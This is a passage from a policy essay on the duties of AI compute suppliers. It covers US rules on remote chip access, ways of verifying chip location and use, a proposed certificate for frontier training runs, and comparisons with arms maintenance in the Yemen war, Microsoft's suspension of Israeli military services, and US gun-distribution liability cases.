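The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) explains when training a model may require a licence. A company may need one to supply chips to a cloud provider that it knows will train a model for a customer from an embargoed country. An American may need one just to help with the training. In both cases, the requirement applies only if the company or person also knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Such knowledge is hard to establish, because a customer can decide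 how to use a general-purpose model after training it.

### The rule on rented chips

The guidance left a large gap. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. So a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in Malaysia. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how firms such as Megaspeed built a business on this gap.

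The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on remote access, in force since November 19, 2026, is meant to close this gap. Its licence requirement applies to data centres anywhere in the world that give companies from embargoed countries or Macau "a significant volume of computing power". The bureau explains in the Federal Register that officials decide applications case by case.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

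12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s.

Frontier labs train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule also covers much smaller projects.

The requirement still applies after the first sale. If a Norwegian data centre buys H200s to serve local banks, then decides to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand. A data centre that was already renting out this much compute to such companies has 90 days from November 19 (until February 17, 2027) to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting comments until January 19, so it may still change the threshold.

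Two data centres count as one if their owners have linked them to work as a single system. This prevents a cloud company from dividing a large cluster into small ones on paper. But a Chinese firm could still rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected providers. It would struggle to train one large model this way, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, but it could run thousands of copies of a finished model much more easily.

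The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS thinks these pose less of a threat. The exemption is reasonable, but it is hard for the data centre to check, because the same chips can recommend products or train a language model. The rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including their indirect owners, but ownership records won't show what a retailer is using the chips for.

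BIS may also be a reluctant enforcer. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, took this as evidence that the Commerce Department resisted the rule until the White House forced it to publish.

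### Location, user and use

Avellar and Grunewald group methods of checking chip exports by whether they confirm where the chips are, who has them or what the chips are doing. They consider only methods that regulators could introduce within about a year and rate how well each would work against state-backed buyers, shell companies and professional smugglers.

| What it confirms | Method | Effectiveness |
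|---|---|---|
| Location | On-site inspections | High |
| Location | Random requests to return a chip | High |
| Location | Measuring how quickly a chip replies to a signal | High |
| Location | Video inspections, with fixed cameras or a guided walk | Medium |
| Location | Tracing export documents | Low |
| User | Thorough know-your-customer checks | Medium |
| User | Audits of those checks | Medium |
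| Use | Audits of how much compute a customer received | Medium |
| Use | Comparing the declared use with the customer's business | Low |

All the methods rated high confirm location. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not test results, but the reasons behind them are persuasive.

Timing a signal can show how far away a chip could be, because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a unique secret key. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a reply that comes back through ordinary fibre within two milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 200 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald report that the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is very little for Nvidia. The company is already developing a version. But the method works only once the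 chip is installed and connected to a network, so it can't detect a theft from a warehouse. A smuggler who took control of the server could also falsify the results.

A return request is simpler. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner a day or two to send those chips to a nearby American embassy. An owner who had smuggled the chips to China would have trouble getting them back in time.

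On-site inspections can miss diverted equipment. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of machines that had already left, and one of the men posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check people's credentials and confirm that the equipment works.

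Use is the hardest to verify. A supplier can check whether an order fits the customer's business, and an unusually large order from a small biology laboratory should prompt questions. But someone with enough money can set up or buy a company whose business would explain the order. The most worrying projects also may not need an exceptional amount of compute, and Avellar and Grunewald point out that developing weapons of mass destruction may be one example.

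An audit of the compute supplied is harder to fool, because it relies on the cloud provider's own records. The provider calculates

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips,

where utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually reach. For 760 H200s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, this gives

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 760 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

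That is about a fortieth of 10²⁶ operations, the point at which California's law on frontier AI begins to apply. The result is useful for enforcing a limit on training runs but not for determining what the customer was doing, since a weather model and a model that designs toxins could use the same amount of computation. A customer could also divide its work among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

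### A certificate for a frontier training run

A domestic frontier lab could truthfully certify its name and purpose, so a useful certificate would also have to include commitments about how the lab will conduct the training, specific enough that the lab could violate them.

The certificate below adapts the one BIS recommends. The right-hand column assumes that the lab rents the chips and that the supplier sees its own billing and usage records, but never the lab's code, training data or model.

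| What the lab would state | Could the supplier verify it? |
|---|---|
| The lab's legal name, its owners and the executive responsible for the run | Yes, mostly from company records |
| The number and type of chips, the data centres and the dates | Yes, from its own records |
| The most compute the run will use, for example 10²⁶ operations | Yes, approximately, for its own chips |
| That the purpose is to train a new general model | Partly, since training has a recognisable pattern of use that a lab could disguise |
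| That nobody outside the lab will use the chips | Partly, from accounts and network connections |
| Any compute the lab will use from other suppliers | No, unless the suppliers share records |
| Which dangerous abilities the lab will test for, and when | No, but an independent evaluator could |
| Which test results would make the lab pause the run | It can read the promise and see whether the chips stop, but not the results |
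| That the lab will report serious incidents within a fixed time | No, although a later disclosure could expose a breach |
| That an independent evaluator may inspect the tests and safeguards | Yes, by asking the evaluator whether the lab allowed it |

A cloud provider has an advantage over an arms exporter because the machines never leave its building, so it doesn't need an embassy official to count them. If an AI lab buys its chips outright and installs them in its own data centre, the seller loses this advantage and has to ask for inspections, as an arms exporter does.

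Even for rented chips, the compute figure is only an estimate, because it depends on an assumed utilisation rate. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 32,000 H200s should take about 90 days at 40% utilisation. If the chips are still busy after 135 days, the same calculation gives a total of about 1.5 × 10²⁶, which is 50% over the lab's limit. But if utilisation was really 30%, the total is only about 1.1 × 10²⁶. The supplier should ask the lab for an explanation before accusing it of a breach.

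The statements about testing and pausing matter most for safety but are the hardest for the supplier to verify, a weakness that arms certificates share. An evaluator with access to the lab could solve much of this problem without revealing the lab's secrets, by telling the supplier only whether the lab ran the tests it promised and whether any result should have stopped the run. The evaluator would need to be independent, since a lab that chose and paid its own could replace one that gave unwelcome findings.

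A written promise that a supplier can't check at signing can become checkable later. If an employee or a public incident report reveals that the lab carried on after a test result that should have stopped it, the supplier can compare what happened with what the lab signed instead of deciding whether the lab was careless by some general standard. The contract can also specify the consequences. But a supplier that files the certificates and forgets them is open to the criticism that an uncheckable promise is worse than none, because it lets the supplier feel responsible without being so.

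Labs would also have reasonable objections. Research plans change during a run, so labs need a quick way to amend the certificate, or every lab will soon be in breach over something trivial. Some suppliers are also competitors, so a lab that rents from Google may not want to tell Google what its next model will be tested for. The lab could give the full certificate to the evaluator and send Google a shorter one listing the chips, the dates, the compute limit and the evaluator's name.

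## Maintenance, support and the power to cut off supply

An end-use certificate records what a buyer promised before the sale. A supplier that continues to service the goods also learns something about how the buyer behaves afterwards, and can respond by withdrawing support.

Suppose a shop sells a hunting rifle to a man with a clean record, and a year later he starts shooting at his neighbours. The shop did nothing wrong by selling him the rifle, and it can't get the rifle back. But if he brings it in for repair every month, the shop has to decide each time whether to help him again, and after the first shooting it knows much more about him. A seller can therefore be blameless for a sale but become complicit by servicing what it sold. Each repair renews that complicity, and the seller can end it by refusing the next one.

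A repairer is also harder to replace than a seller. An air force can choose among fighter jets from several countries, but once it has bought one, it needs the right parts and people who know the aircraft. Declassified UK points out that Saudi Arabia can't buy spare parts for its British jets from Russia or China. An exporter can therefore rarely defend maintaining the jets by arguing that somebody else would do it, even though that argument may be right about the original sale.

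### BAE Systems and the war in Yemen

*UK Personnel Supporting the Saudi Armed Forces* (Lewis and Templar, 2018) reports that British Tornado and Typhoon jets made up just under half of Saudi Arabia's combat aircraft during the war in Yemen. BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, had about 6,200 employees in Saudi Arabia in 2016 to support the jets and other equipment. A 1973 agreement called for a plan to replace foreign staff with Saudis, but by 1980 British officials privately doubted that the Saudi air force would ever operate effectively without foreigners.

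In 1986 Britain promised that its civilian and military personnel would stay in Saudi Arabia during a war for the "arming and support" of the Tornado jets, though they could not take part in the fighting. The promise applied whether or not the war was lawful. Foreign Office officials had warned that it could expose Britain to accusations of an undercover role in unlawful military adventures. The defence ministry removed the commitment from a draft, but the final version included it.

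When Saudi Arabia began bombing northern Yemen in 2009, BAE's managers told staff to stop loading weapons. A former armourer told Lewis and Templar that foreigners still did the maintenance at night. After the larger war began in 2015, Saudi personnel did the basic work at the forward base, according to a former senior manager, but for major servicing the jets went back to their main bases, where foreign staff worked on them.

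The best-known estimate of how soon the jets would have stopped flying without this help comes from a single former BAE technician, who had recently worked on Typhoons at an air base in Taif. Speaking anonymously to Channel 4's *Britain's Hidden War*, broadcast on April 1, 2019, he said that without BAE's staff, "in 7 to 14 days there wouldn't be a jet in the sky". The Guardian's *The Saudis Couldn’t Do It Without Us* (2019) repeated the line that June, attributing it to "a BAE employee", although he had already left the company.

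His figure is an informed guess about one type of aircraft under wartime demands. Nobody tested it, and it doesn't cover the American jets in the Saudi fleet. But others agreed that the Saudi air force depended on foreign support. Yahya Assiri, a former Saudi officer who had managed the supply of Typhoon parts at the same base, told Channel 4 that the Saudis could not keep the aircraft flying without the British. Bruce Riedel of the Brookings Institution wrote in 2018 that the air force could not fly if either Britain or the United States stopped its logistical support (quoted in CAAT, *UK arms to Saudi Arabia*, 2025). Whether the right figure is two weeks or two months, BAE's withdrawal would probably have made a large difference.

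BAE's chairman, Roger Carr, told shareholders in 2018 that the company was "not involved in any part of prosecuting, planning or executing the war". BAE argued that its employees did not load the bombs dropped on Yemen. The technician disagreed, saying that "if you fix the gun and then they shoot people you're still involved". Lord Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor for England and Wales, compared BAE to someone who prepares a car for a bank robbery. He said that if BAE concluded that the air force was breaking the laws of war, "criminal liability stares them in the face".

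The technician was right that it matters little who attaches the bomb if the jet can't take off without BAE's work. Macdonald's comparison is less exact, because the robbers want the car only for the robbery, while the Saudi air force also had to defend its own country against drones from Yemen. BAE's staff could tell from servicing the jets how heavily the air force was using them, but not what their bombs had hit. Others were collecting that information, including Britain's defence ministry, which by early 2019 had logged 410 alleged violations of the laws of war by the coalition.

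BAE could also point to its own government's approval. Most of its services in Saudi Arabia needed no export licence, so officials did not review them one by one, and a pause in new arms licences would not by itself have stopped them. But BAE was working under contract to the British defence ministry, which is stronger evidence of official approval than a licence. Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, promised in March 2015 to support the Saudis "in every practical way short of engaging in combat". The government also appears to have had the right to suspend the whole arrangement once war broke out, after consulting Saudi Arabia, but it chose not to. Ministers therefore bear much of the responsibility, though BAE still had to decide whether to keep taking part.

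People who wanted Britain to stay argued that its presence restrained the Saudis. Sean Bell, a retired air vice-marshal who had overseen weapons sales in Saudi Arabia, said that without British involvement the bombing would have been "a lot worse". The evidence for this is thin. Larry Lewis, an American adviser who spent more than a year in the Saudi operations centre, told Channel 4 that British and American officers normally worked in a converted closet on a different floor from the operations room. Most strikes did not go through the centre. Participants in the seminar that Geneva Academy reported on said that France's arms sales did not give it the leverage to moderate the war either. A customer also has little reason to listen to a supplier that promises to stay whatever happens, as Britain did.

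### What a supplier can take back

To show how help to rebels can be irrevocable, Christensen imagines three states that support the same group, one with weapons, one with troops and one with air power. If the rebels start killing civilians, the second state can recall its troops and the third its jets, but the first has lost control of its weapons. It can refuse to send more ammunition, but the rebels can keep using the guns. He calls weapons "a gift that keeps on giving", and adds that this would change if, in future, suppliers could make them destroy themselves by remote control.

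The same problem arises when the buyer is a state, although complicated weapons that need constant servicing are a partial exception. A supplier's control over AI compute depends on whether the customer owns the chips or rents them.

| What the supplier provides | What happens if it stops | When the customer feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Rifles | The army keeps the ones it has | When ammunition or spares run out, perhaps after years |
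| Support for Typhoon jets | The jets stop flying | Within 7 to 14 days, on the technician's estimate |
| Chips that the customer owns | The chips keep working | When the customer needs more or newer ones |
| Updates to software and firmware, the basic software built into a device | The chips run on old versions, without repairs for new faults | Gradually |
| Rented chips | The customer loses access | At once |

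A chip maker could gain more control by building something like Christensen's remote switch into its products. This would help against smugglers, but a hacker who learned to operate the switch could also turn off a hospital's chips. Many lawful buyers would also refuse to depend on hardware that a foreign company could disable.

Christensen notes that a state cannot "untrain" rebels it has taught to fight. Similarly, even a cloud provider that only rents out its chips cannot take back a model that a lab has finished training on them. The lab can copy the model to another provider and run it on far fewer chips than the training needed. A cloud provider therefore has much more power over a model before and during training than afterwards.

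### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The system reportedly recorded millions of calls a day and let officers replay them, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use*. Leaked documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data stored in the Netherlands, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200.

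An earlier internal review had found no breach of Microsoft's terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. This time, the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate (Microsoft, 2025). The investigators worked from Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements and emails, and did not open the customer's files.

On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence that the Israeli defence ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the ministry still receives software, professional services, cloud computing and AI services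 such as translation, and Microsoft still helps to protect Israel against cyberattacks.

Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) called Microsoft's decision to end the Israeli military's access to technology used for mass surveillance "an important first step". The decision probably did not stop the surveillance. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit involved appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's August report, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli security official said the cut-off would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the armed forces. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft would not explain how it would prevent the military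 from moving the work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

In May 2026, while its internal investigation continued, Microsoft reportedly placed its Israeli branch under its French office, and several managers in the branch's government division left, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that the company finished its main review on June 4. Its factual findings had not changed, but it promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts, a way for employees to report concerns anonymously, and a review of how it applies its policies when a project or the political situation changes. The last measure is the most useful, because a contract that was harmless when signed may become harmful later.

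The services that Microsoft kept providing are still in dispute. A coalition of legal groups sent the company a second warning on December 7, 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) argues that these services probably contribute substantially to Israeli violations of international law.

### Whether the power to stop creates a duty

A supplier's duty to stop comes from its own contribution to a customer's wrongdoing, not from its ability to stop. A water company could hamper an army by cutting off water to its barracks, but it has no general duty to do so whenever the army behaves badly. The ability to stop matters because it removes an excuse. A company that services jets or rents out chips cannot say that it is too late to do anything, as a company that sold rifles last year can.

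A more defensible principle is that a supplier must withdraw a service once it has good evidence that the service contributes substantially to a serious wrong, unless withdrawing it would do more harm than continuing. This would have required BAE to stop servicing the jets that bombed Yemen if Saudi Arabia could have defended itself without them. The principle supports Microsoft's decision to disable the storage and allows the company to keep protecting Israeli hospitals from hackers. Translation is harder to judge, since an army can use it to talk to aid workers or to read intercepted messages.

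A supplier's promise to help does not oblige it to take part in a serious wrong, even if the customer has relied on that promise. An air force that has bought British jets can't replace them in a month, and a frontier lab may have promised its own customers a model that it can train only on one provider's chips. Such reliance matters more to how a supplier withdraws than to whether it may withdraw. A company that encouraged a customer to depend on it should give more warning and more help with the change. Saudi Arabia would have had little reason to be surprised by a suspension, because its agreement with Britain allowed one.

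A cut-off can also hurt people who had no part in the wrong. The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk* reported in October 2026 that Microsoft's decision had complicated the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of joining the October 7 attacks. Israel's Shin Bet security service had given the FBI six recordings of his calls. Its representative said Israeli authorities had been unable to reach the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked access. Al-Muhtadi asked the court to halt authentication of the recordings, and no ruling has been reported. The copies may be good enough, but Microsoft could have reduced the risk by releasing particular files for court cases under supervision, without returning the unit's whole archive.

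A provider that cut off a frontier lab could harm many more people, including doctors and businesses that use the lab's existing models. It could spare most of them by stopping only the training of new models. That would not be enough if an existing model were dangerous, for example because the lab had already lost control of it.

A duty to stop wrongdoing might also encourage suppliers to spy on their customers. It would be absurd for Microsoft to read everybody's files in order to prevent mass surveillance. Its investigation drew a good deal from its own business records, but Smith thanked the Guardian because the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. A supplier that won't read its customers' data should at least take seriously any credible warnings from journalists, employees and evaluators. If the customer is an AI lab,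 the supplier can use billing and chip records to see that a training run is continuing, then ask an independent evaluator whether the lab should have paused it.

The hardest objection to answer is that a supplier could use this power arbitrarily. Smith defended the decision by saying that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and that every company decides what to offer its customers. This is a good defence for a company whose customers can easily go elsewhere, but it is less reassuring from one of the few that can supply computing on this scale, because the same freedom would let it cut off a newspaper that criticised it or a lab that competed with it. Customers who know this may try to please the supplier even if it never threatens them. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was within the rules, which helps, but Microsoft wrote the rules, chose the investigators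 and made the decision.

### Notice and graduated steps

A cloud provider with good evidence that a lab is training a model recklessly could proceed in four steps:

1. Tell the lab what the evidence is and set a deadline for a reply.
2. Refuse to supply any more chips until the lab has answered.
3. Pause the training run, but leave the lab's other services and data alone.
4. End the contract, giving the lab time to retrieve its data and its users time to move.

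The deadline lets a lab correct a mistake before it loses anything, and stating the evidence makes it harder for the provider to invent a pretext. The last two steps protect the lab's users. These measures would restrain the provider more if both companies agreed to them in advance and an independent party could review a pause.

But long notice would defeat the purpose. If a training run lasts 90 days and the provider gives 30 days' notice on day 70, the lab will finish the model before the notice expires. The provider therefore has to be able to pause the run while the dispute continues. A pause does limited damage because labs save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one.

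It would still be expensive. Suppose the lab is using 32,000 chips at $3 per chip per hour. A week's pause wastes

32,000 × 24 × 7 × $3 ≈ $16 million

of computing time. If the provider had to bear this cost whenever an independent reviewer found the pause unjustified, it would have a strong reason not to pause a run out of spite or to help its own models. It would also have a reason to ignore weak evidence of a very large danger, so the reviewer should ask whether the pause was reasonable when the provider ordered it, and not whether the model later proved safe.

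Sometimes a provider should suspend service without warning and hear the customer's side immediately afterwards. A smuggler who hears that a provider is about to close an account will move the work elsewhere, much as Unit 8200 moved its data. A lab that is losing control of a model may have only hours to contain it. A lab given notice could also copy its half-trained model to another provider, although in a chip shortage it might struggle to find enough capacity to finish the training.

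## What firearms liability law says about careless distribution

A supplier can cut off a customer only if it knows who the customer is, and gunmakers often don't. They mostly sell to wholesale distributors, who sell to shops, who sell to the public. By the time a pistol turns up at a murder scene, it may have changed hands several times. Since the 1990s, American shooting victims and cities have argued that this distance doesn't excuse the maker. Under their theory, known as negligent distribution, a gunmaker is at fault if it keeps supplying dealers when it has reason to know they feed the criminal market.

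Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a gunmaker can be negligent without intending a crime or knowing about a particular one. But a victim who sues has to prove that the maker owed the victim a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the injury. Gunmakers have usually argued that they owed no duty to strangers and that a criminal, not the maker, caused the harm.

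### A few shops and many crime guns

Guns often reach criminals through straw purchases, in which someone who can pass a background check buys for someone who can't. A shop assistant has good reason to be suspicious when a woman buys twenty identical pistols while her boyfriend chooses them.

The best-known evidence about such shops comes from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that licenses gun dealers. When police recover a gun, the ATF can use its serial number to trace it from the maker to the first retail buyer. In February 2000 the agency reported that 1,020 of about 83,200 licensed dealers and pawnbrokers, or 1.2%, accounted for over 57% of the crime guns traced to active dealers in 1998. This suggested that a maker could do a lot of good by no longer supplying a small number of shops.

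The figures are old, and since 2003 Congress has restricted the release of tracing data about individual dealers. A trace shows where someone first bought a gun, but it doesn't prove that the shop did anything wrong, since a burglar may have stolen the gun from a careful owner. Large shops also have more traces because they sell more guns. Suppose police trace 50 of the 10,000 guns that one shop sells in a year, and 20 of the 100 that another sells. A maker that dropped the shop with the most traces would drop the first, even though only 0.5% of its guns were traced, compared with 20% of the second shop's.

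Changing what one bad source sells can still help. In 1999 a gun shop near Milwaukee stopped selling small, cheap handguns after publicity about how many of its guns police had traced to crimes. Daniel Webster, Jon Vernick and Maria Bulzacchelli found in a 2006 study that the number of recently sold guns recovered from the city's criminals then fell by 44%. Contrary to the inconsequence argument, criminals evidently did not all go to another shop. But this was one city, older guns were still available, and the study did not show that fewer people were shot.

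### *Hamilton v. Beretta*

In 1995, relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers in a federal court in Brooklyn. Stephen Fox, whom a friend had shot and permanently disabled, later joined them. Nobody found the gun that injured Fox, but there was evidence that the friend had bought it from the boot of a car. The claimants said the manufacturers had oversupplied states where gun laws were weak, knowing that traffickers would carry the surplus to New York.

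A jury found 15 makers careless but awarded damages only to Fox and his mother, about $4 million in total. Since nobody knew who had made the gun, the court divided liability among three makers according to their shares of the national handgun market. Beretta's share was 6.03%, so it owed

$4,000,000 × 0.0603 ≈ $241,000.

The federal appeal court then asked New York's highest court whether state law imposed such a duty, and whether damages could be divided by market share. That court, the New York Court of Appeals, answered no to both questions in *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001). It reasoned that the chain from maker to victim ran through too many other people, including distributors, shops, buyers and thieves. A duty to everyone a handgun might injure would also have almost no limit, and the claimants had not shown that more careful selling would have kept guns from the shooters. New York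 courts had used market shares in cases about a drug that was identical whoever made it, but gunmakers sold in different ways, so a maker's market share was a poor measure of the danger it had created.

However, the court suggested that a maker might have a duty to stop supplying particular distributors if it knew, or had reason to know, that they consistently sold large numbers of guns into the illegal market. The claimants had no evidence of this and had instead challenged broad types of sale.

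*Williams v. Beemiller*, a later New York case, came closer to holding gun suppliers liable. The claimant was wounded by a gun that an Ohio dealer had sold in a sale of 87 handguns, too many to be plausibly for home defence. He sued the maker, the distributor and the sellers. According to the New York Appellate Digest, the appeal court accepted that a defendant's relationship with the person who causes harm can create a duty, and it allowed the suit to continue. In 2019 the state's highest court dismissed the claim against the dealer, but only because New York courts had no jurisdiction over him.

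Some courts elsewhere allowed claims that gun makers had created an illegal market by oversupplying the areas around a city. A New York opinion published by Casemine cites examples from Chicago and Boston. Neither case led to a verdict against the makers, and the Illinois Supreme Court rejected the Chicago claim in 2004.

### The 2005 immunity statute and Sandy Hook

Congress stopped most of these cases with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most civil suits against makers and sellers over the criminal misuse of their guns. *Supreme Court Blocks Mexico's Gun Lawsuit* (Obermeier, Faucette and Nolette, 2025) describes the act as a response to a spate of lawsuits against gun companies. Its supporters thought it unfair to make companies pay for crimes committed with a lawful product that worked as designed, and feared that legal costs alone could bankrupt the companies.

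The statute has several exceptions. The most contested one allows a suit if the company knowingly violated a state or federal law that applies to selling or marketing guns and the violation caused the harm, so ordinary carelessness in choosing dealers is not enough.

Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut used this exception to sue Remington. In December 2012 a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults there with a rifle made by Bushmaster, a brand Remington owned. His mother had bought the rifle legally. The families argued that Remington had violated Connecticut's law on unfair trade practices by advertising the rifle for attacking people. One advertisement read, "Forces of opposition, bow down."

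In 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that a general consumer law counted as one that applies to marketing guns, because the state had long used that law against advertising that encouraged dangerous behaviour. The court rejected the families' broader theory that selling such a rifle to civilians at all was negligent. In 2022 Remington's insurers agreed to pay nine families $73 million.

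No court ever found Remington liable, and the families would have struggled to prove that advertising influenced a gunman who used his mother's rifle. The case shows that a company can lose its protection from lawsuits because of what it encourages buyers to do, even if every sale is legal.

### Mexico's case and the difference between indifference and help

In 2021 Mexico sued seven American gunmakers and a distributor over the guns reaching its drug cartels. Mexico has one gun shop and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year. According to its complaint, as many as 90% of the guns recovered at Mexican crime scenes came from the United States. Mexico argued that the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales to the cartels' suppliers, which, if true, would bring the suit within the exception for knowing violations.

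A district court dismissed Mexico's case, an appeals court revived part of it, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. The case never reached trial, so the justices had to decide whether Mexico's allegations, if true, would amount to aiding and abetting.

Mexico made three main allegations. The first was that the makers supplied dealers they knew to be selling illegally. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the opinion, replied that Mexico had not identified those dealers and that the makers mostly sold to independent distributors, not directly to dealers. The second was that the makers did not supervise dealers, for example by banning bulk sales, although Smith & Wesson had promised stricter dealer conduct in a 2000 agreement. Kagan treated this as a failure to act, and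 wrote that failing to make independent dealers obey the law does not make a manufacturer their accomplice (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2025). The third was that some guns appealed to cartels, such as a Colt pistol engraved with the face of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata, but Kagan replied that millions of law-abiding people might like them too.

A company is not an accomplice to a crime merely because it knows some buyers will misuse its product and doesn't stop them. To be one, it has to do something that helps the crime and is meant to make it succeed. The morphine wholesaler in *Direct Sales* did this by encouraging one doctor's enormous orders.

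The Supreme Court had applied similar reasoning in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). After an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, a victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American law that makes those who aid terrorism liable to its victims. The family argued that the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, yet failed to remove it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user and had no particular connection with the attack. It added that the result might be different for a supplier that served a customer in an unusual way, or sold goods so dangerous that supplying them to a terrorist group would itself count as help.

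Gunmakers arguably do more than fail to stop rogue dealers, because each shipment is an act and a maker can end its contribution by not sending the next one. This argument holds when the maker can identify the dealer. If the ATF tells a maker that a particular shop is arming traffickers, any further shipments to that shop are the maker's choice, even if a distributor delivers them. The argument is weaker when the maker knows only that some shops are dishonest, because then its only sure way to avoid helping them is to stop selling guns.

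Mexico therefore lost largely because it did not name the dealers who broke the law. This gives gun makers a reason not to find out who those dealers are, much as the British reading of the Arms Trade Treaty gives ministers a reason not to investigate.

The Supreme Court also did not decide whether the makers were careless. The immunity statute required Mexico to prove participation in a crime, but its strongest complaint was about poor supervision. Other suits remain possible, as Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses in its title. A company that never asked where its guns went could deserve blame even if it met the Court's standard.

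### State laws that make carelessness a violation

Several states have tried to make such suits possible again. In 2021 New York required gun companies to use "reasonable controls and procedures" to keep their products from traffickers, straw purchasers and others who cannot legally have them. California, Illinois, New Jersey and other states have passed similar laws. A company that knowingly fails to introduce such controls violates a law about selling guns, so a victim can invoke the exception to federal immunity without proving that the company helped a trafficker.

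These laws name firearms because a federal appeal court held in 2008 that New York's general nuisance law did not qualify. The gun industry argued that the 2021 law defeated the purpose of the immunity statute and was too vague to obey. The same court refused to strike it down in July 2025 because it found that Congress had deliberately left room for state laws on selling guns. It did not decide whether any particular suit could succeed.

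The industry is right that "reasonable" is vague, because a company and a jury may interpret it differently after a massacre. But a fixed list of controls would go out of date, and traffickers would quickly learn it. For a manufacturer whose guns reach thousands of shops, a duty to run a sensible checking system is also fairer than liability for every bad sale.

### Chip distributors and resellers

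No immunity statute protects chip makers, but negligence suits against them would face many of the same obstacles as *Hamilton*. If a smuggled accelerator helps a Chinese laboratory design a missile, it is hard to identify who has been injured, and harder still to prove that this chip made the difference. Export law avoids the problem because the government can punish an illegal sale before anyone is hurt. Its "knowledge" standard is easier to meet than the participation Mexico had to show, but harder than the "reason to know" in *Hamilton*.

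Resellers abroad are also liable under American export law, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, because the rules still apply to the chips when they change owners. But American investigators may need a foreign government's cooperation to see a reseller's records, so they depend heavily on companies higher up the supply chain, which can turn a reseller away without going to court.

Some chip diversion closely resembles gun trafficking. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. C4ADS says the trade is almost certainly larger than its count. Nvidia could easily overlook a shipment of that size among its sales, but a distributor that saw the same reseller's name on several of them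 should notice the pattern.

A chip maker can ask for better information. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia told Super Micro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. Mexico wanted roughly this kind of supervision from gunmakers. Such checks depend on the auditors being honest, and the later Super Micro indictment gives some reason to doubt that they are.

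### Megaspeed

The most important test of these ideas is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips on a huge scale. American officials have said little about it. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) gives this timeline:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation.
- In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
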